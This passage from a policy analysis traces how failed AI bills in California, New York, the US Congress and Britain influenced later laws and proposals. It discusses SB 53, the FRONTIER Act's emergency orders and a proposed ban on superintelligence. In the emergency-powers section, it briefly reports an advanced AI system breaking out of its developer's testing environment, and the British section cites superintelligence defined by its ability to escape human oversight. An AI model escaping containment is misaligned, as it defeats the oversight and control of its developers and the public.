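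On a more charitable reading of the veto message, Newsom may have objected to combining a crude threshold with heavy duties. A law that imposes audits, shutdown capability and liability on a few large developers but misses dangerous small ones places a heavy burden on the public for only partial protection. A disclosure law with the same gap is less burdensome and is meant to do less. The phrase "stringent standards" supports this reading. But this reading also makes the weight of the duties the deciding reason for the veto, and the two bills differ most in that respect.

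SB 53 allows much smaller fines than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 set the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. It covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million. Committee staff called its enforcement "much more lenient", and Newsom signed it although he had asked for severe consequences.

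Even so, comparing the two bills cannot isolate one reason Newsom signed SB 53, because other circumstances also changed in the year between them. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which left a larger gap for states to fill, and Newsom had said in the veto message that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. Anthropic, one of the companies the law would cover, backed SB 53. Newsom could also present the bill as the product of his own experts' work. Any of these might have made him more willing to sign, even if the bill's duties had not been lighter.

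The bargaining model therefore needs to treat a veto and its message as separate sources of information. Wiener learned from the veto that SB 1047 went beyond what Newsom would accept, but following the message to the letter would have led him to a different and probably less popular bill. For drafters in other states, the bills a governor later signs are a better guide to what that governor will accept than the reasons given for an earlier veto.

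### What California's law owes to SB 1047

The order of events is the easiest of the five conditions for influence to satisfy here, because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before Wiener's new bill existed.

The successive versions of SB 53 show that its drafters started from the vetoed bill, SB 1047, and then cut provisions. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the September amendments recast "safety and security protocols" as frontier AI frameworks. The older phrase came from SB 1047, so SB 53 used the vetoed bill's name for its central document until a few weeks before signature. Earlier versions of SB 53 also included audits and a power to adjust the bill's scope by regulation, as SB 1047 had, but neither provision is in California law. A comparison of only SB 1047 and the enacted statute would miss these similarities.

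Staff discussing which developers the later bill should cover wrote that it "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". They had no obvious reason to overstate the vetoed bill's influence. The trade groups, which had opposed both bills, told the committee that the working group "arose out of" the veto. Wiener had the most reason to claim the connection, but he did not mention SB 1047 in the statement that staff printed, perhaps because he thought that reminding colleagues of a vetoed bill would hurt the new one.

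Some provisions may appear in both SB 1047 and SB 53 because the bills drew on a common source, which weakens the case that those provisions came from SB 1047. In 2024 staff wrote that SB 1047's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already said they did, and in 2025 Anthropic wrote much the same about SB 53. The duty to have a written safety plan could therefore have come into both bills from company practice. SB 53's compute threshold could have come from either SB 1047 or Biden's order. It did not come from the EU's AI Act, the other law that staff named as an inspiration, because that law uses a different figure, 10^25 operations.

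Much of the similarity between the bills also comes from the same people working on both. Wiener wrote both bills, two of the three sponsoring groups were the same, and both bills went through a committee chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. At least the opening paragraphs of the staff's explanation of AI, including the example of Netflix's recommendations, are almost the same in the analyses of both bills. The failed bill may still have influenced SB 53, but this overlap makes SB 53 weak evidence that a failed bill can persuade people who weren't involved in it.

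The official record does not settle whether California would have passed a similar law without SB 1047. The working group would probably not have existed, and without its report, SB 53 would have lacked its main argument and Newsom might not have signed it. Wiener might still have tried to pass such a law. Newsom agreed in his veto message that the state should act before a catastrophe, and he may have been open to a light disclosure law in 2024 if someone had offered one. In that case, SB 1047 delayed the law by a year.

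The votes do not show softening up either. Nine senators opposed SB 1047 and none opposed SB 53 in its first Senate vote, but SB 53 required less. Both bills included CalCompute and whistleblower protection, but the governor did not object to either in his message vetoing SB 1047.

### New York's rewrite

New York's governor could negotiate a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes a law after it is signed. Newsom lacked that option, since a California governor who dislikes part of a policy bill must sign or veto the whole bill. A New York governor can therefore sign a bill that a California governor who wanted equally large cuts might veto.

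The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was in several ways closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It used SB 1047's terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" and, as SB 1047 would have, barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. While the act awaited Hochul's decision, the California Assembly committee's staff compared it with SB 53. The RAISE Act would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It had no counterpart to SB 53's report on each new model or its yearly review of the definitions. Staff also listed whistleblower protections, but they cited the bill's "A" print, so that item may not apply to the later "B" print that went to Hochul.

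The fines are the most suggestive sign that the RAISE Act drew on SB 1047. Under the RAISE Act, a developer could have paid up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a repeat. These sums are exactly 10% and 30% of $100 million, the training cost at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply. New York's drafters may have converted SB 1047's percentages into fixed sums. This is only a plausible guess, because tripling a penalty for repeat offenders is fairly common in American law.

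Hochul had complained that the duties were broad and unspecific, and the remedy was largely to adopt California's text. Her stated and effective reasons are easier to compare than Newsom's, because she and the legislature had to write down what would satisfy her. Her complaint has some substance, since SB 53 is more specific than the June text about what a company's safety document must contain. But vagueness would not by itself require lower fines, and the terms announced in December 2025 reduced the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. A wish to give companies the same rules in both states, and a lighter burden than the legislature had voted for, explains the rewrite better than vagueness does.

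Some of New York's own choices survived. The 72-hour deadline stayed, and so did a higher fine for repeat violations, although fines now start from California's figure of $1 million. The Department of Financial Services gained a role that no California agency has under SB 53, including the power to make rules, which could matter a great deal if the department uses it. Still, the central duties and the vocabulary now follow California. The RAISE Act became law with the same title and sponsors, but it lost enough of the provisions that the legislature approved in June to belong somewhere between the laws and the failed bills.

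Two claims of influence remain to be tested. The first is that SB 1047 shaped the June text. SB 1047 came first, and the shared terms and matching penalties are distinctive enough to make a connection likely. The shared 72-hour deadline is weaker evidence, because the EU's data protection law has set the same limit for reporting data breaches since 2018, and drafters could have taken it from there or from the many rules that followed. The record contains no statement by New York's drafters that they worked from SB 1047. The textual evidence is still good, but it cannot show whether they borrowed from the bill itself or from an advocacy group that had kept its language in circulation.

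The other claim is that the June text shaped the final law. The evidence for judging this is the chapter amendment, which records what Hochul and the legislature agreed to keep and replace. They kept little of the June wording, and most of the replacement text came from SB 53, a California law already in force. SB 1047 influenced that text mainly indirectly, through what Wiener and the working group had carried into SB 53. New York's bill may also have influenced California's law. California's committee staff had the New York bill when they assessed SB 53, although nothing in their analysis shows that California's drafters copied from it.

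The June bill probably had its largest effect by forcing Hochul to sign it, veto it or negotiate a rewrite before the end of 2025, once both houses had passed it. New York might well have adopted something like SB 53 later anyway, as Illinois did in July 2026. In that case, the legislators who voted for the RAISE Act gained about half a year, a shorter reporting deadline and a department with the power to write rules.

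## What the congressional record shows

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so there is no federal statute to compare with a failed federal bill. But members have kept proposing new versions since 2023, and comparing these versions shows which ideas they kept after a defeat.

### Three early Senate proposals

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. They wanted an independent federal body to license and audit companies that develop the most sophisticated general-purpose models. They held hearings on the plan but never turned it into a bill.

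Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, led a narrower effort with three colleagues. Their April 2024 framework covered only the risk that AI would help someone carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and it listed several agencies that might handle oversight. The bill that followed in December 2024 would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release. But that Congress had only about two weeks left, and Romney retired when it ended. The bill had no real chance of passing that late, and at most it left a text that other legislators could reuse.

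Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The act would bar developers of the most advanced models from releasing them without taking part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It has not passed.

The bills of 2026 show little direct trace of these proposals. The sponsors' summaries of the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act mention none of them. The closest matches are two proposals from the past few weeks, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares in the newsletter Transformer. The MONITOR Act, by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as a licensing system would. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would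 put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, which resembles the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program.

These similarities are too general to show influence. The United States already uses licensing to control drugs and nuclear reactors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed it for AI at a Senate hearing that Blumenthal chaired and Hawley attended in May 2023, four months before the two senators' framework. A staff member drafting a licensing bill in 2026 could have taken the idea from the framework, from Altman or from the Food and Drug Administration.

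The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft includes text from an older federal bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a basis in statute. Senators first introduced that bill in 2024, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute, but the bill lapsed. The June draft also revives a plan that Obernolte cosponsored in 2023 for a national pool of computing power and data for researchers.

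So the best-documented carryover from earlier bills in Congress concerns an agency and a research program that few people opposed. It did not last long in this form. In the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan kept the frontier rules but left out the research and workforce titles. They also made a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the regulator instead of CAISI.

### The moratorium and its successors

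The failed federal proposal with the longest-lasting influence would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. House Republicans put it in their budget bill in May 2025, and it lost by 99 votes to 1. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, writes that it would have replaced those laws "with essentially nothing".

The Senate was considering the budget bill under rules that exclude provisions without a budgetary purpose, so Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause from a ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had objected, then agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause, and Cruz voted to remove it.

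Cruz's vote is a reason not to read the margin as evidence that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who favored preemption gained nothing by voting to keep it. The result showed only that this version could not pass. The removal still mattered for California, which probably could not have enforced SB 53 if the House version had become law.

Supporters next tried to add the measure to the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress almost always passes it, but that attempt also failed. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said that the two sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article also describes a $150 million lobbying war over states' rights to regulate AI.

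President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The broadband condition came from the Senate version of the moratorium. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, Trump also asked advisers to write a preemption proposal for Congress.

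The resulting White House framework of March 2026 was narrower than the moratorium. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and could decide how their own agencies use AI, but should not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Obernolte and Trahan then drew the same distinction between developing AI and using it in every preemption clause they wrote.

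All of these versions rest on the complaint that fifty states will produce a "patchwork" of rules. The word appears in Trump's order and in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the July announcement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. The shared word is poor evidence that the later proposals grew out of the earlier ones, because American businesses have made the same complaint about state rules on privacy and other subjects for decades. The involvement of the same legislators is better evidence. Obernolte supported the moratorium, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, and a year later accepted federal duties on developers in exchange for preemption. Cruz, who led the Senate effort, is now negotiating a bill that would also override state laws.

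This looks more like the bargaining model than softening up. Supporters learned from the 2025 vote that the Senate would not bar state laws without offering something in return. In their next bill, they offered something and asked for less.

### From June to December 2026

The Great American AI Act draft of 4 June ran to 269 pages, much of it on education and jobs. Its preemption clause covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office listed some of the laws it would displace: a California act requiring developers to summarize their training data, part of another California act on marking AI-generated content, and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office said the frontier laws would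 be "federalized", but Roll Call found no difference in the draft between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state rules into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. The Institute for Law & AI was more sympathetic. It advised against passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent start.

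The FRONTIER Act made both of those changes. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate model development for other reasons. But the clause names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets, and the summary mentions no expiry date. The July bill was therefore harsher on those three laws than the June draft, because it would displace them permanently instead of for three years.

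Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who sponsored both texts, said that input from researchers, experts and civil society had produced a better bill. This is a sponsor's account that the draft drew useful feedback. It doesn't show which critic persuaded whom, since several had asked for much the same thing.

In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of some models and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published the text, and Reuters relied on two aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks, so the terms may have changed since. Cruz had canceled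 a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying that child safety should come first.

By then the House was not moving quickly either. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the floor.

On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Representative Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), reversing Carson's complaint about the June draft almost word for word. The full draft of the SAFE AI Act followed on 2 December, according to Beyer's press release, carried by Targeted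 News Service. Schiff released the MONITOR Act at about the same time.

| Proposal | State laws | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (May–July 2025) | House version barred enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (4 June 2026) | Displaces laws aimed at model development, for three years | No emergency orders in the sponsors' summary; attorneys general can seek injunctions |
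| FRONTIER Act (23 July) | Bars state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model, with time limits |
| Senate talks (September) | Overrides state laws; exact scope unpublished | Government can block release; company can go to federal court |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (19 November) | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Government can block dangerous models |
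| SAFE AI Act (outline 19 November, text 2 December) | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act (about 1 December) | Leaves stronger state laws in place | No release of an advanced model without federal approval |

Preemption therefore shrank from one House proposal to the next and then disappeared. Hashim and colleagues, who favor strong regulation, call its absence from all three recent bills "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They may be treating the matter as closed too soon, because the Senate negotiators had not given up on preemption when Reuters described their talks.

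Obernolte, who introduced the July version of the FRONTIER Act, has not joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking. Preemption may have been what kept him on the bill, but the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor without it. Maloy, who represents Utah, said that the SAFE AI Act leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards, so some Republicans evidently see state power as a reason to support a bill.

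Kingdon's account predicts that a proposal returns smaller and cheaper. SB 53 and the record of preemption fit that prediction, but in Congress the proposed duties on developers grew. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues say that no earlier bill directly addressed this kind of pacing, and that CAISI could in effect use the power to ban fully automated AI research. Concessions after a defeat don't easily explain why later bills would impose more on developers. A change in what members believed about the danger fits better.

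### Emergency powers

This change is clearest in the power to stop a model, which the June draft lacked. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte lists published safety frameworks, audits, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million a day. Officials would have had no special power to intervene if a company followed the rules and its model still turned out to be dangerous.

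The July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure runs as follows:

1. An outside verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. On a preliminary finding, the Secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
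3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary penalty, and a willful violation would be a crime.

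The reason for this addition is uncertain. An advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment the week the bill was introduced, and one of the sponsors, the Republican Erin Houchin, cited the incident in her statement. But the incident came too late to explain the bill, since the sponsors could hardly have designed and agreed on such a procedure in a few days. They may have been responding to critics of the June draft or to earlier incidents. SB 1047 may also have influenced the procedure, but the resemblance is not close. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets an official order them to do so.

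Every proposal in the table after July includes some power to block a model. The FRONTIER Act may have started this, or the other drafters may have reacted to the same events. Its influence is easier to see in the debate over a rival bill. In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Critics were already treating the FRONTIER Act as the minimum for a serious bill, although it had not received a vote.

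### Rules without a bill

While members of Congress were drafting bills, the Trump administration was already regulating frontier AI in practice. At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal agency reviews of new frontier models. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's licensing regime would "in effect" formalize what the administration was already doing. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

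California's legislature cut compulsory audits from SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act, which would require them, has not left committee. The White House set its deadline without waiting for either. If developers comply, they will have taken on one of the most contested duties in the failed bills through a White House deadline rather than a law. Some of the officials who set the deadline probably knew those bills, but outside audits are so common in finance and other industries that the duty alone cannot show where they got the idea.

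Executive action also complicates any claim that one bill led to another. When three bills of late 2026 all let the government block a model, their drafters may have copied each other or may have been writing existing practice into law. In June, OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the day after Trump's order and two days before the Great American AI Act draft, as Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The 269-page draft was not written in the three days after the order, so the similarities between these texts must come from earlier conversations or from ideas that everyone involved had already heard.

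Executive action can also influence bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That clause makes most sense if officials might otherwise use other means. If the bill had become law, the government would have gained a clear emergency power but could no longer have improvised with other powers to address the same risk.

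A statute passed by Congress would be more durable than Trump's executive order, which a later president could revoke, as Trump revoked Biden's. Supporters of the present controls therefore have a reason to want a statute, and companies that dislike the controls have a reason to want one with hearings and time limits.

### The FRONTIER Act after January

Democrats take control of Congress when the current one ends on 3 January 2027. Thune will no longer control what reaches the Senate floor, and Cruz will no longer set the Commerce Committee's agenda. Obernolte will be in the minority, and Trahan, who has just argued that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to set rules for AI, will be in the majority. The FRONTIER Act will fail unless Congress acts in the next four weeks, but its main Democratic sponsor will then have a much better chance of passing a successor.

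Trahan's bill is an unusually good test of inheritance because anyone can write down now what would count as evidence of it. The July text has several features that another drafter would be unlikely to come up with independently. Orders expire after 45 and 90 days. The heaviest duties begin at $5 billion in revenue combined with $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Verifiers judge developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a phrase that was already in the June draft. If Trahan reintroduces the bill, these details will reappear, but that will show only that she reused her own text. They would be stronger evidence of inheritance in a Senate bill, a state law, or a later version of the SAFE AI Act.

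Preemption is the provision to watch, because the administration has asked for it since 2025. A Democratic majority can pass a bill in the House without Obernolte's vote, but it will need some Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require, and then either Trump's signature or two thirds of both chambers. If a 2027 bill includes preemption to win Trump's signature, the moratorium's supporters will have got part of what they wanted from a Congress their party no longer controls.

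The SAFE AI Act would take effect more slowly than its sponsors' language suggests. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the bill in its first weeks, companies would not face the main duties until the second half of 2028. Until then, oversight would depend on the administration's own arrangements.

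## What the British and Canadian records show

Most of Britain's failed AI bills came from members who had no power to get them passed, while Canada's came from the government. Comparing the two countries therefore helps show how much a failed bill's influence depends on who proposed it.

### What a private member's bill can do without passing

A private member's bill may get a debate, in which a minister has to state the government's position on the record. Other members can quote that statement back when circumstances change. The bill also provides a complete legal text, which committees and campaigners can cite when someone objects that no workable law exists.

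The procedure determines how much debate and government response a sponsor gets. A peer's bill can have a full second reading debate with a ministerial reply. An MP who uses the ten minute rule gets one short speech. Another MP may reply, but ministers don't have to.

The best evidence of Parliament's less visible influence concerns government bills. *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), by the political scientists Meg Russell and Daniel Gover, traces more than 4,000 amendments to twelve government bills. Nearly all the successful amendments came from ministers, but many of these responded to points that other members had raised earlier, often in their own amendments, which they had withdrawn or lost. Ministers also changed bills before introducing them, to avoid trouble in Parliament.

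These findings are a reason to look beyond whether a private member's bill passes. They don't apply perfectly to such bills, though, because ministers wanted the twelve bills to pass and critics could threaten to delay or defeat parts of them, whereas ministers lose nothing when a peer's separate bill lapses.

In the 2025 dispute over AI and copyright, pressing amendments to a government bill achieved more than introducing a separate bill. Lord Holmes's bill would have made developers disclose the copyrighted material they trained on, but it did not get a second reading that year. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, pursued a similar aim by amending the government's data bill, and the Lords repeatedly voted for versions of her amendment. She did not win the disclosure duty, but ministers agreed to sections in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that required them to report on AI and copyright.

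### Lord Holmes's bill

Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill covered AI of every kind and had no compute threshold. Its main provision would have created an AI Authority to work alongside existing regulators, check that they took account of AI and look for gaps between their responsibilities. The bill provided for sandboxes, in which businesses test new products under a regulator's supervision. Businesses that developed or used AI would have had to appoint an AI responsible officer to see that they used it safely and without bias. Haynes Boone's *Private Members Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, a law firm's summary, adds that suppliers would have had to give customers health warnings and a chance to refuse consent, and that businesses would have had to allow audits by auditors accredited by the Authority.

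Much of the bill restated government policy. The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 had given regulators five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means of redress. Holmes's bill listed the same five in almost the same words. The white paper also backed a sandbox for AI, and Britain's financial regulator had run one for finance since 2016. A minister who later endorsed any of these ideas may have been repeating the department's own policy. Holmes added the Authority, the responsible officers and a legal duty behind the principles, so these are better places to look for his influence.

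At the second reading in March 2024, the Conservative minister Viscount Camrose declined to support the bill because the government preferred to rely on existing regulators. Peers passed it anyway, as they often do with private members' bills. UK Parliament's page for the bill, last updated on 29 May 2024, still lists the original November 2023 text as the current version, so they apparently made no amendments. Peers therefore did not have to agree on the details, which makes the vote weaker evidence of support than it looks.

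Camrose, now a former minister, appears in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* as a supporter of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. His support is a poor test of Holmes's influence, although it looks like the change of mind that softening up should produce. In 2024 Camrose was speaking as a minister and had to follow the government's line, so he may not have changed his mind since. ControlAI also wants rules for frontier models, whereas Holmes wanted a regime for all AI.

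Holmes reintroduced the bill in essentially the same form in March 2025. After it lapsed again, he used a one-hour question for short debate on 4 June 2026 to ask ministers about a cross-sector AI bill. According to Hansard, he again called for statutory principles, responsible officers, labeling and public engagement. Several other peers wanted legislation but did not agree on his version. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, opposed a single AI regulator and favored a short law requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles, which he traced to the government he had served in. Baroness Harding proposed a commission like the one that studied human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Young of Acton opposed further regulation because he thought it would favor large companies.

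The closest match to Holmes's bill in current policy is the AI growth lab, a government plan to let companies test products under modified rules. In a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), a minister cited the lab in reply to a Labour MP who had asked for a space for businesses to experiment. Holmes's bill may have helped keep the idea under discussion, but the white paper and the financial sandbox are more obvious sources.

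### The bill that ministers promised

After its election in July 2024, Labour promised binding rules for frontier developers that were much narrower than Holmes's bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes ministers as drafting a bill on public safety risks from frontier AI. In October 2025, a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the new year. The witness quoted the government as saying the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected it to do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT.

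In a debate on 29 January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer complained that the government had published neither a consultation nor a draft AI bill. Lord Taylor of Warwick pointed out in Holmes's June debate that the next King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills, did not mention an AI bill.

By then ministers were answering requests for a bill by pointing to other laws. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told MPs in May that existing rules apply to AI at the point of use, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government new powers over chatbots. In a July transcript, also from Westminster Brief, a minister answered peers by citing a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute.

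Holmes's bill probably did not inspire Labour's promise. It passed the Lords two months before the election, so it could have influenced the promise, but the promise included none of Holmes's own additions. There is also a more obvious reason that frontier AI was on the agenda: the Conservative government had hosted an international summit on it at Bletchley Park three weeks before Holmes introduced his bill.

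The promised bill has no published text, but campaigners have found it useful because ministers can't dismiss their own commitment as easily as they can an opposition peer's bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, published by LabourList in December 2025, urged the government to keep its promise and to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal in the same bill. ControlAI's campaign statement also calls on the government to keep its promise.

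### A bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI wrote the bill that Alex Sobel introduced under the ten minute rule on 8 September 2026. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the draft, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the group says it presented a full draft bill to the prime minister's office.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage British security by neutralizing or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends on what a system could do to the state, not on how much computing power its developer used. But nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat an army, and the bill's ban would already have failed by the time the answer was clear.

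The draft therefore regulates earlier warning signs:

- Ministers would monitor large suppliers of computing power, who would have to record their customers.
- Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.
- Automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work without a person approving each stage, would be a crime.

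Intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence could bring a life sentence. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The drafters probably took these figures from the Online Safety Act 2023, which sets the same maximum fines.

The draft would affect current AI development, not only a hypothetical future system. If a developer's work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume it carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence. New frontier models are often better at hacking than their predecessors, so ordinary progress could trigger this presumption. A government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain has reason to refuse such a bill even if it shares Sobel's fears.

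On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach, though Figueiredo reported that it was exploring narrower action on national security risks.

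The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, went further at the Labour conference. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese's publication partner Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks a civil claim from the owners but is probably not committing a crime. Narayan also avoided the central question of whether Britain should have a ban, since data centers can be built and copyright law can change. Still, his reply suggests that he found it easier to claim a ban existed than to argue against having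 one.

Like Kidron, Sobel has tried to amend a government bill. He and ControlAI proposed a change to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment defines superintelligence partly by its ability to "escape human oversight", which the definition in Sobel's later bill does not mention. An amendment like this would do much less than a ban, and a minister who wanted narrower action could accept it or write another version.

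The campaign continued after ministers rejected Sobel's bill. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced a debate on 26 October led by Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports ControlAI. In November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described Lake's debate as the Commons' first on the subject. That overstates the debate's novelty, because MPs had debated AI safety in December 2025.

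Much of the support behind this activity came before Sobel's bill. In June, Lord Watson told the Lords that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's campaign. Sobel put the number at over 125 in a PoliticsHome article about the bill. The bill gave these members something specific to support, and without it, the letter to Burnham would probably have taken a different form. But the campaign was a source for the bill, the letter and at least some of the debates, so their similarity is not evidence that the bill persuaded anyone new.

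### Two committees ask for legislation

Sobel chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each house. On 14 September, six days after he introduced his bill, the committee called for a dedicated AI law. Its inquiry had begun in July 2025, and its recommendations, which don't include a ban on superintelligence, were quite different from his bill's. It wanted a single AI regulator, clearer duties for everyone from designers to users, and prior approval for systems with a high risk of harming human rights. According to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the uses to be banned might include subliminal techniques and some profiling or biometric surveillance.

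Holmes's bill is a more plausible influence on this committee. His AI Authority and the committee's proposed regulator would both oversee AI across sectors, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill 2024-26 Alert Sample* records that the group Human Rights Solidarity mentioned his bill in written evidence to the committee. That shows only that the committee could have drawn on the bill. The summary of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) names neither Holmes's bill nor Sobel's, but this is weak evidence against Holmes's influence, since summaries seldom credit sources. The EU's AI Act explains more of the detail in the committee's proposals, since it also sorts systems by risk and bans subliminal manipulation and some biometric uses.

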